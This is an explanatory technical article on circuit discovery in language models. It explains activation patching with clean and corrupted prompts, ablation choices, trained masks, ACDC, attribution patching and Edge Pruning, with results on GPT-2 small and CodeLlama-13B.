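# Pairing clean and corrupted activations to find circuits in language models

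## Clean runs, corrupted runs and masks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained neural network computes. Much of their work on language models is a search for circuits, which are small sets of a model's parts that suffice for one behaviour, such as picking the right name to end a sentence. A common way to find a circuit is to run the model on an original, or clean, prompt and on a corrupted prompt, which has a small change that gives it a different right answer or none. Researchers then swap internal values between the two runs and see how the output changes. At first they did this by hand, one part at a time. Newer methods train a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine, for all parts at once, whether the model uses the clean value or the corrupted one.

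### The residual stream and the circuit

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, receives text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Between input and output the model carries one long vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. A layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. A later layer can add a vector that cancels an earlier one, but it cannot overwrite anything, so the stream at any depth is a running sum of the starting vectors and every output so far. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer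 Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put this in one line:

$$y_i = f_i\left(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\right)$$

Here $y_0$ denotes the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), $f_i$ is the i-th layer, and $y_i$ is its activation, the vector of numbers it computes on this input. Because a layer's input is a sum in which layer 3's output, for example, is a separate term, a researcher can replace that term in the input to layer 7 and leave the original in the input to layer 8.

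A transformer has two kinds of layer, attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel and move information from one token position to another. Each head has a QK matrix, which determines which tokens it attends to, and an OV matrix, which determines what it writes into the residual stream from those tokens. Both matrices are products of the head's weights. An MLP processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, the model used in most early circuit research, has 12 attention layers of 12 heads each and 12 MLPs.

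A model can be drawn as a graph in which each part is a node and each term that one part contributes to another's input is an edge. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, but definitions differ on how much a subgraph must do to count as one. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, define a circuit as a minimal subgraph that suffices to compute the task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, require only that a sparse subgraph recover a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They add that whether a subgraph qualifies depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

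How finely the graph divides the model also matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced by hand how GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence. Their nodes were attention heads at particular token positions, and the circuit had 26 heads. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) represented the same model as a graph with about 32,000 edges. Their algorithm, ACDC, tries to remove edges one after another. For a task about years, it kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

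### Activation patching

*How to Think About Activation Patching*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a model as "an enormous mass of different circuits", many of them active on every prompt. For example, a good model continues the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations also encode that the text is in English and that it makes a statement about a location. Deleting a part of the model will hurt the answer if that part served any of these purposes, and the experimenter cannot tell which.

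A second prompt narrows the question. "The Louvre is in" shares the language, the grammar and the type of fact with the first prompt and differs in the landmark, so a swap of activations between the two can only bring out parts that deal with the landmark. Replace the second prompt with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum and the same experiment locates the parts that store the language. The procedure, activation patching, goes like this:

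1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations (the clean run).
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those too (the corrupted run).
3. Run it on one of the two prompts again, but overwrite the activation of one chosen part with the value from the other run. Everything after that part recomputes as usual (the patched run).
4. Compare the output with that of the unpatched run, then move on to the next part.

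Several groups developed versions of this within a few years. In 2020 Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis, which traces an effect through intermediate variables, to language models, and Geiger and colleagues worked with interchange interventions, which give one part of a model the value it had on another input. Meng and colleagues (2022) used noise instead of a second prompt to find where a model stores facts. Wang and colleagues added path patching, which changes what a node sends along chosen paths only, whereas ordinary patching changes the input of every later part that depends on the node. Hanna and colleagues used path patching to replace the layer 10 MLP's direct contribution to the logits while layer 11 still received the original output.

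In step 3, either run can receive the other's value. Denoising, as Heimersheim and Nanda call it, puts clean values into the corrupted run to test whether a part is enough to restore the right answer. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run to test whether the answer needs that part. These tests establish different things. For example, suppose parts A and B of a circuit feed a part C, and only C affects the output. Each part has the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

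Suppose first that C computes A AND B. Inserting the corrupted value of either A or B into the clean run changes C to 0, so noising finds all three parts. Inserting the clean value of only one input into the corrupted run leaves C at 0 because the other input is still 0, so denoising finds only C.

Now let C compute A OR B. Corrupting only A in the clean run leaves C at 1 because B is still 1, and the same is true of corrupting only B, so noising finds only C. Restoring either A or B in the corrupted run brings C back to 1, so denoising finds all three.

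Heads behave like the AND when a later one depends on an earlier one, and like the OR when they are redundant. Wang and colleagues found redundant heads in GPT-2 small, called "Backup Name Mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output only after someone knocks out the heads that normally do it. Such backups usually compensate only partly, so the original part's effect is still visible. In a case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the measured effect was about 30% of its real size.

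Denoising can also miss part of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's clean value restores the answer, because that value already includes the head's contribution, so this test alone would not reveal the head.

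These blind spots carry over to automated methods, most of which work in the noising direction, keeping the circuit clean and inserting replacement values everywhere else. Conmy and colleagues tested this on a toy transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, using zeros as the replacement value. ACDC removed the first head it examined without hurting performance, and then had to keep the second. Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask, also recovered only one head.

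### What to put in place of an activation

Replacing an activation to see what depends on it is called ablation, and the replacement need not come from a second prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, observe that the details vary greatly between papers and that the field has not agreed on a best practice. Each choice of replacement reflects an assumption about what it means to "switch off" part of a model.

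Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, on the assumption that 0 represents the absence of information. Wang and colleagues object that 0 is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may depend on a part's average output as a constant offset, so removing it does damage unrelated to the task. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice.

Mean ablation replaces a part's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, so the result depends on which prompts are in the set. In Wang and colleagues' task, every sentence repeats one of its names, so an average over such sentences would still contain the information that some name occurs twice, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, one sentence template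 at a time, so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, which makes a second prompt unnecessary. This method assumes that the noise removes the relevant fact without disrupting the rest of the model's computation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the result is highly sensitive to the noise level, and that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right completion.

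An activation can also be replaced with its value on a randomly drawn prompt (resample ablation), which assumes that one draw is as good as another. Li and Janson's "optimal ablation" instead uses a constant found by training, which assumes that the fairest replacement is the constant that harms the model least.

Corrupted-value replacement, also called interchange ablation or counterfactual patching, replaces a part's value with the one the same part computed on the corrupted prompt. This assumes that the feature under study is the only relevant difference between the two prompts. The method misses parts that respond only to what the prompts share. For example, if the prompts are about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as national leaders, patching finds the parts that distinguish the two people but misses any part that represents the fact that the answer should be a country.

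The main argument for replacing activations with corrupted values is that these stay closer to what the model normally encounters. Conmy and colleagues, following Chan and colleagues (2022), argue that zeros and averages both push the network too far from any state that a real input could produce. An average of many vectors may not resemble any one of them, and the later layers learned their weights on real vectors. A corrupted value is one that the same part of the model computed on an almost identical sentence. Bhaskar and colleagues give the same reason for using corrupted values in their masks.

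In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) offer some evidence, which they call tentative. One head in the first layer of GPT-2 small normally attends from the second mention of a name to the first and signals the repetition, which helps the model. Under Gaussian noise this attention largely disappeared, and the head then scored as harmful on two of the three metrics. This did not happen when Zhang and Nanda swapped in another name from the sentence, and the heads that copy names attended as before, with the roles of the two names exchanged.

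The argument that pairs keep the model within its usual range applies only to each inserted value on its own. No prompt would produce a run with clean values in some parts and corrupted values in others, so pairs can at most keep the model closer to that range. Regardless, the choice of replacement affects which parts an experiment finds.

### Three tasks and their pairs

Most of the methods use the same three tasks, usually on GPT-2 small. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must end a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In greater-than (GT), it must complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year. In gendered pronouns (GP), it must choose the pronoun that fits a first name.

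| Task | Clean prompt and answer | Corrupted prompt | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (Mary) | "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | It flips to John |
| IOI, third name | the same (Mary) | "When Mary and John went to the store, Katie gave a drink to" | It disappears: Mary and John both fit |
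| GT | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" (33 to 99) | "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17" | The lower bound falls to 01 |
| GP | "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" (he) | "That person is a really great friend, isn't" | It disappears: nothing indicates a gender |

IOI is popular because it has a simple solution that a person can write down: list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. GPT-2 small is good at the task. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 examples, it gave a higher probability to the right name than to the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

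Their own corrupted sentences used three random names. Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the second mention of the giver with the receiver's name, which produces another valid IOI sentence with the opposite answer. The version with Katie comes from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), which changes only the second mention of the giver. *Beyond Patching* (2026) does the same, pairing a sentence that names Lauren and Laura and has Lauren give a kiss with one in which a third person, Kristen, gives it.

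Flipping the answer and removing it are different experiments. The sentence "Mary and John ... Mary" still contains a repeated name, so a part that only detects repetition can have nearly the same activation in both runs, and exchanging the names' roles will not expose it. Using a third name, such as Katie, removes the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda say this corruption traces what is specific to the IOI setting, whereas an exchange of roles traces which name is the indirect object and where it stands. The corrupted run also favors John after an exchange of roles, but no particular name when Katie is used. *Beyond Patching* makes this distinction somewhat less clear, since its dataset records "Lauren" as the answer to the corrupted sentence although "Laura" would fit equally well.

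Formal definitions of a corrupted prompt also differ. Bhaskar and colleagues require a small change to the clean prompt that would change the label, while Conmy and colleagues require only that the task not be present in the prompt.

The GT pair fits neither description well. The corrupted prompt still poses a greater-than question, and every right answer to the clean prompt is also right for the corrupted one. But the corrupted prompt lacks the information that years up to 32 are too early, so a part fed with 1701 will raise the probability of wrong years such as 15 or 20. The tokenizer is probably part of the reason for choosing 01. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes 1700 as a single token and most other years of that century as two, so a prompt with 1700 would not line up with the clean prompt token by token.

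For GP, Conmy and colleagues replaced the name with "That person", following Mathwin and colleagues (2023), who studied the task first. It is just as easy to build a pair that flips the answer. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* uses such a pair for a related task. The correct next word is "herself" after the clean prompt, "Katherine can't help", and "himself" after the corrupted one, "He can't help".

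### Masks, faithfulness and sparsity

Patching one part at a time reveals little about whether a set of parts is enough to produce the behaviour. The direct test is to keep the proposed circuit on clean values, give everything else corrupted ones, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Hanna and colleagues did this for their hand-made GT circuit. Their score was the probability the model gives to years after the start year minus the probability it gives to the rest. The intact model scored 81.7%, and the circuit scored 72.7% when everything outside it had activations from the 1701 type of prompt. When the circuit received the corrupted input and the rest of the model received the clean one, the score fell to −36.6%.

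A mask turns this test into something a computer can optimise. Give the edge from part j to part i a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and let part i receive, in place of $y_j$, the mixture

$$z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j$$

where $\tilde{y}_j$ is the activation of part j on the corrupted prompt. At 1 the edge carries the clean value; at 0 it carries the corrupted one. The values in between have no interpretation of their own. They are there because gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, needs quantities it can change by small steps, and in Bhaskar and colleagues' version a threshold turns them into plain zeros and ones once training has ended. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. A mask can equally well sit on nodes, or on directions inside a weight matrix.

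Training needs a measure of how well the masked model imitates the full one. That is the circuit's faithfulness, and the usual yardstick for it is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here P is the full model's distribution on the clean prompt and Q is the masked model's. The KL divergence is 0 when the two are identical, and larger values mean a worse match. Suppose the full model gives Mary 0.9 and John 0.1. If the masked model has lost the answer and gives each name 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If it gives the opposite answer, with 0.1 for Mary and 0.9 for John, the divergence is 1.76. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for the fully corrupted run, because that worst case is much larger for a pair that flips the answer than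 for one that removes it. Zhang and Nanda account for this when they use KL in patching by scoring a part by how much restoring it reduces the corrupted run's divergence.

KL divergence compares the whole output distribution of the masked model with that of the original model, so it favors agreement even where the original model is wrong. The main alternative, the logit difference, compares only the right answer with one wrong answer. It measures performance on the task more directly but ignores everything else the masked model might predict.

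Faithfulness alone would be trivial to achieve. A mask of nothing but ones reproduces the full model exactly and explains nothing. Hence the second quantity, sparsity, the share of nodes, edges or directions that the mask removes. Bhaskar and colleagues minimise the KL divergence subject to a required level of sparsity. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, put both aims into one loss,

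$$\mathrm{KL} + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

where the $m_k$ are the mask values and the coefficient λ sets the price of keeping anything. Raise it and the circuit shrinks while the imitation gets worse. No setting is the correct one, which is why comparisons between methods usually plot faithfulness over a range of sparsities.

In their experiments on GPT-2 small, the mask covered singular directions, the orthogonal channels into which a weight matrix can be split. It removed about 91% of them on IOI at a KL divergence of 0.21, and about 95% on GT at 0.23. The two circuits are about equally faithful by KL divergence, but the rate of exact matches was 77% on IOI and only 33% on GT. This is probably because the model spreads its probability on GT over dozens of admissible years, so a slight shift is enough to change which year is most likely.

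Wang and colleagues had said that a circuit should be faithful, minimal (with no irrelevant nodes) and complete (with every node that the model uses for the task). Sparsity is a rough substitute for minimality. Neither loss has a term for completeness, and pressure towards sparsity works against it. For example, if two heads feed an OR, so that either one is enough, dropping one leaves the KL divergence unchanged and lowers the sparsity penalty.

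## Masks over connections: subnetwork probing and Edge Pruning

Conmy and colleagues compared two main ways of finding a circuit automatically: their own greedy search, ACDC, and an older method, subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over a model's nodes. Subnetwork probing did not originally use corrupted prompts, so they had to rework it. A year later, Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning, which instead masks the edges, or connections between nodes. It trains a number for each edge by gradient descent. The gradient it uses is the same product that attribution patching, a method that needs much less compute, uses as its score.

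### Greedy search and trained masks

ACDC starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each node it goes through the incoming edges one at a time, gives each its corrupted value, and measures the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise the edge gets its clean value back. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 kept nine heads, all of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. With τ near 0.004, the search kept 443 of 32,923 edges. The resulting circuit included "negative" heads, which lower the score of the right name, and several heads that the manual work had not documented.

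ACDC never revisits a decision, so its result can depend on the order it tests the edges in. Conmy and colleagues worked from later layers to earlier ones and reported one task where the order affected the result. ACDC is also slow, because each test needs its own run of the model. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cuts its running time by up to 80% by keeping full numerical precision only for the attention head under test. But the number of tests still grows with the number of edges, and a model with 13 billion parameters has almost four million edges.

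A trained mask avoids the one-by-one search. Cao, Sanh and Rush designed subnetwork probing in 2021 for a different purpose, which was to see whether part of a network retains linguistic information that a simple linear classifier, the probe, can read out. Their mask multiplied the model's weights, so a mask value near 0 shrank a part's output towards 0. Conmy and colleagues made three changes:

1. They dropped the probe and kept only the mask.
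2. They trained the mask to match the full model's predictions, usually by KL divergence, whereas the original minimised the negative log probability of the right label.
3. They applied the mask to activations, with 1 standing for the clean activation and 0 for the corrupted one.

The third change makes subnetwork probing use pairs of clean and corrupted activations. Originally, a mask value of 0.3 scaled a head's output to 30%. In the new version, it mixes 30% of the clean output with 70% of the corrupted one. The mask still applied to nodes, so it could not keep a head and drop one of its connections. To compare the result with ACDC's, they counted every edge between two surviving nodes as part of the circuit.

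### Corrupted values against zeros

Conmy and colleagues scored the methods against circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. They varied each method's setting from strict to lenient and recorded what share of those circuits' edges it found and what share of the other edges it wrongly included. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. They ran this test once with corrupted values and once with zeros. Besides IOI and GT, they used a docstring task, in which a small four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function with the right variable name.

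| Task | ACDC, corrupted values | ACDC, zeros | Subnetwork probing, corrupted values | Subnetwork probing, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| GT | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |

The trained mask did worse than chance on all three tasks when it used zeros, but came within 0.05 of ACDC on each when it used corrupted values. ACDC also did better with corrupted values, but the difference was smaller, except on IOI, where ACDC fell close to chance with zeros.

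This comparison somewhat favours corrupted values. The researchers who made the answer key also used activations from other prompts, and for IOI and GT these prompts were of the same types that Conmy and colleagues later used for corruption. A method that inserts similar values is likely to find similar edges. The key is also imperfect, since the manual IOI circuit has a KL divergence of 0.44 from the full model when everything outside the circuit has corrupted values.

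The advantage of corrupted values disappeared on the induction task, which has no known circuit to check results against. In this task, a two-layer model has to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B ... A" it should predict B. Conmy and colleagues measured how closely circuits of various sizes imitated the model, and all their methods generally did better with zeros than with corrupted values. They could not say why, but tentatively suggested that zeros do more damage to parts of the model that work against the right answer.

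They also ran a control on networks with shuffled weights, which should have contained no induction circuit. Subnetwork probing could still reduce its loss there when it used zeros, and to some extent when it used corrupted values. All methods imitated the trained network much better than the shuffled one, so they were detecting real structure. But gradient descent on a mask can evidently also build a partial imitation from parts that do not form a circuit.

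### How Edge Pruning mixes the two runs

Edge Pruning applies the mixture given earlier to every term of a part's input:

$$y_i = f_i\left(\sum_{j<i}\left[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\right]\right)$$

The sum runs over the embeddings and all earlier parts that feed part i. The corrupted activations $\tilde{y}_j$ come from a run of the full model on the corrupted prompt and stay fixed. The model recomputes each activation $y_j$ during the masked run from the mixture that part j receives.

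So $y_j$ can differ from its value in the clean run. If the mask sets all edges into a head to 0, the head receives exactly what it received in the corrupted run, so $y_j$ equals $\tilde{y}_j$ and the masks on its outgoing edges have no effect. An edge can carry information about the clean prompt only if other open edges connect it back to the input.

The formula also makes the model store more. An ordinary transformer needs only the running sum in the residual stream. In Edge Pruning, each part adds up its own mixture of earlier activations, so the model must keep those activations separate. Bhaskar and colleagues call this a disentangled residual stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 MLPs and the embeddings, so it must store about 157 vectors per token position instead of one, and the same number again for the corrupted run. Each head also has separate incoming edges for its query and key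 (the two sides of the QK matrix) and for its value (the input to the OV matrix).

The LessWrong post *How To Do Patching Fast* describes a similar implementation, which stores the outputs of all the model's parts in one array per run and multiplies the difference between the two arrays by the mask. One pass through the model can then patch any set of edges.

Other methods apply the same interpolation to single neurons or to directions inside a weight matrix.

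### Hard-concrete masks and the sparsity target

The number of edges that remain open, which sparsity is meant to reduce, has no useful gradient because it changes only in jumps. Bhaskar and colleagues handle this with the hard-concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2018. For each mask value, training adjusts a parameter log α, and the model draws the value itself at random in every step:

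$$u \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\epsilon, 1-\epsilon), \qquad s = \sigma\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right)$$

$$z = \min\left(1, \max\left(0,\; 1.2\,s - 0.1\right)\right)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, ε is one millionth, and 1/β is 2/3. The second line stretches the range to −0.1 through 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, so some draws are exactly 0 or 1. At log α = 0, about 3% of draws are 0 and about 3% are 1. At log α = 3, about 71% are 1 and almost none are 0. As training raises or lowers log α, the mask value becomes nearly certain to be 1 or 0, respectively, and it has a usable gradient along the way.

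The loss adds a sparsity term to the KL divergence:

$$\lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

In this formula, s is the current sparsity and t is the target. Ahmad and colleagues, in the loss quoted earlier, fix the penalty for an open edge or direction in advance. Here the coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ change during training by gradient ascent, so the penalty grows while the mask's sparsity is below the target. On GPT-2 small, the target rises steadily from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Its final value can exceed 1, which no mask can reach. Bhaskar and colleagues found that runs tend to settle slightly below the target, so a target above 1 pushes them to higher sparsity.

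Training edge masks alone did not reliably make the circuit sparse enough. Edge Pruning therefore also trains a mask for each node and multiplies it with the masks of the node's outgoing edges, so one value can shut off hundreds of edges. After training, it averages all the mask values and finds the rounding threshold that sets that fraction of them to 1. This threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. The published scores are for the rounded circuits, which can behave somewhat differently from the soft ones optimised in training.

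### The gradient of one mask value

Write $h_i$ for the input of part i, the sum inside the brackets in the masked run. The mask value $z_{ji}$ occurs in one term of that sum. Neither activation in the term depends on it, since $\tilde{y}_j$ is fixed and the model computes $y_j$ before it reaches part i. The derivative of the input with respect to the mask value is therefore just the difference between the activations, and the chain rule gives

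$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ji}} = \left(y_j - \tilde{y}_j\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}$$

where L is the loss, and the product also sums over token positions. For example, suppose the clean activation minus the corrupted one is (2, −1) and the loss gradient at the receiving part is (−0.3, 0.1). Their product is −0.7, so raising the mask value by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.07, and gradient descent will open the edge further.

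If the clean and corrupted activations on an edge are identical, the gradient of the faithfulness term with respect to the edge's mask is exactly 0, no matter how much the receiving component depends on this input. Only the sparsity term then acts on the mask, and it removes the edge. Removing it doesn't reduce faithfulness, because the corrupted value is the same as the clean one, but the circuit diagram will lack a connection that the model uses.

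Attribution patching uses the same product. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed it as a fast estimate of activation patching, which needs a new run of the model for every part. The method treats the model as locally linear, so the effect of replacing an activation is roughly the change in the activation times the slope of the output metric. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass supplies the slopes for the whole model. Nanda estimated a speedup of about 30,000 times for scoring every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

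Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). In the notation used here, an edge's score is

$$\Delta_{ji}L = \left(\tilde{y}_j - y_j\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}$$

with all slopes taken in the full model on the clean prompt. EAP averages the scores over many pairs, ranks the edges by absolute size and keeps the top k. In the full clean model every mask value is 1, so the score is the gradient of the mask value at that point with its sign reversed. The sign changes because removing an edge moves its mask value down from 1 to 0. Nanda works in the other direction, inserting clean values into the corrupted run, which corresponds to the gradient with all mask values at 0.

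*How To Do Patching Fast* gives a short proof of this identity, which an older pruning method already relied on. In 2019, Michel, Levy and Neubig scored each attention head by the derivative of the loss with respect to a factor that scales the head's output. Setting this factor to zero makes the output zero. Conmy and colleagues replaced that zero output with the corrupted activation and noted that the score then equals the attribution patching score, apart from an absolute value.

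### What repeated optimisation adds

EAP calculates this product for one state of the model, with all edges open. Edge Pruning calculates it thousands of times, for masks that have already closed or partly closed other edges. This makes a difference when edges interact. Take two edges that feed an OR, with clean values of 1 and corrupted values of 0, and let the output be a smooth version of OR:

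$$C = 1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)$$

The derivative of C with respect to $z_1$ is $1 - z_2$, which is 0 when both edges are open. The derivative with respect to $z_2$ is also 0 there. EAP therefore gives both edges a score of 0 and ranks them last, although removing both edges lowers C from 1 to 0.

Training the mask with the loss $(1-C) + 0.1\,(z_1 + z_2)$ lowers both values at first, because only the penalty acts. Once $z_2$ is below 0.9, the gain in $C$ from raising $z_1$ outweighs the penalty, and gradient descent pushes $z_1$ back up. The same applies with $z_1$ and $z_2$ swapped. Any small imbalance, which the random draws of the hard-concrete mask would supply, then determines which value rises to 1 and which falls to 0. The trained mask therefore keeps one of the edges and preserves the behaviour.

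Repeated steps also make KL divergence usable as the loss. With all edges open, the KL divergence is at its minimum of 0 and has no slope. Syed and colleagues note that attribution patching fails in this case, so they used metrics such as the logit difference. In Edge Pruning, random draws and the sparsity term move the mask to nearby points, where the KL divergence does have a slope.

Even without interactions, a single slope can poorly predict the effect of moving all the way from the clean to the corrupted value. Nanda found that the estimate worked well for small changes, such as replacing one head's output, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's edge scores correlated only weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and were, on average, about twice as large. For the outliers they examined, the metric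 flattened out on the way to the corrupted value, so the initial slope overestimated the effect.

Despite these errors, EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues' explanation is that the ranking of the edges matters more than the size of their scores. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) refined EAP into EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients to average slopes over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. This helps with flat or curved stretches between the two inputs, but EAP-IG still scores each edge without accounting for which other edges will be missing from the final circuit.

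### Results on GPT-2 small

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on IOI, GT and GP. They left out subnetwork probing, saying it had done much worse than ACDC, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow gaps in the scores with corrupted values. Unlike earlier researchers, they tested each circuit on examples they had not used to find it. They corrupted each example by filling its template with the values from another example chosen at random.

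The main IOI dataset in the Edge Pruning paper has 30 sentence templates. The table gives each circuit's KL divergence from the full model and the running time on one H100 GPU, with about 96.6% of the edges removed.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | not run |
| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
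| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

A model that picks one of the two names at random would have a KL divergence of about 0.69. ACDC's circuit is worse than that at this sparsity, and EAP's is far worse. Averaging over more pairs did not help EAP, so the problem is in the estimate itself. Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows with more data because the method always takes 3,000 steps of 32 examples, just enough to see about 100,000 examples once.

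In the paper's best-known comparison, an Edge Pruning circuit for IOI with 98.8% sparsity is as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 96.8% sparsity, which has 2.65 times as many edges. But ACDC's KL divergence was already 0.92 at 96.6% sparsity, so both circuits probably imitate the model poorly, and the table is better evidence for Edge Pruning than this ratio.

The advantage was also limited to the harder tasks. On GP and a single-template version of IOI, all three methods performed similarly at low sparsity, and Edge Pruning was only slightly ahead at high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that local tests and linear estimates work well enough on simple tasks. Edge Pruning's overlap with the manual circuits was slightly better than ACDC's on IOI and slightly worse on GT. Bhaskar and colleagues give this measure little weight because the manual circuits also came from testing one part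 at a time.

Very sparse circuits lose much of the behaviour. A GP circuit with 99.79% sparsity, small enough to draw, chose the right pronoun only 55% of the time. A GT circuit of similar sparsity had a KL divergence of 0.40.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested each edge in the circuits by removing it once from the full model and once from the circuit, then comparing the damage. Edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. However, some edges mattered slightly in the circuit and not at all in the model, as you would expect if the mask had discarded their backups. They advise researchers to verify any finding about a circuit on the full model.

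Edge Pruning takes more compute than EAP, so Bhaskar and colleagues proposed running EAP first and training a mask only on the edges it keeps. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) pursues this approach. In the OR example, however, EAP could drop both redundant edges because their scores are 0, and the second stage would be unable to restore them.

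### A circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They trained one mask on prompts that gave an instruction and another on few-shot prompts, which gave three solved examples. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

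| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Trained with an instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Trained with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The instruction circuit keeps 0.03% of the edges and loses less than three points of accuracy. It gives the same answer as the full model in only 90% of cases, so it reproduces the model's behaviour somewhat less closely than its accuracy suggests. The two circuits share far more edges than chance would predict, and each works fairly well on the other type of prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both, with some additional parts for each.

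A list of a thousand edges doesn't by itself explain how the circuit works. In one small region of the circuit, they found a head in layer 8 that attends from an operator ("and" or "or") to the token before it, and a head in layer 10 that attends from the next operand back to the operator and reads the earlier head's output. Together these heads could compute the value of a simple expression. The attention pattern also appeared when the left-hand side was itself a nested expression. They speculate, but did not test, that the model guesses the nested expression's value first and checks it later.

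### Compiled models with known circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit for a language model, but it is known for a small transformer built with Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues that translates a short program into the transformer's weights. Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two such models, one that computes the proportion of x's so far in a list and one that reverses a list, and it recovered both circuits perfectly.

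For this test, however, they replaced the removed edges with zeros and used no corrupted prompts. The result shows that gradient descent on edge masks can find a correct circuit, but it does not validate the use of corrupted prompts.

There is direct evidence that pairs are harder to use here. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the same two programs with both kinds of replacement. Its AUC was 1.0 on both programs with zeros, but with corrupted values it was 0.679 for proportions and 0.200 for reversal. Subnetwork probing also did better with zeros on both programs.

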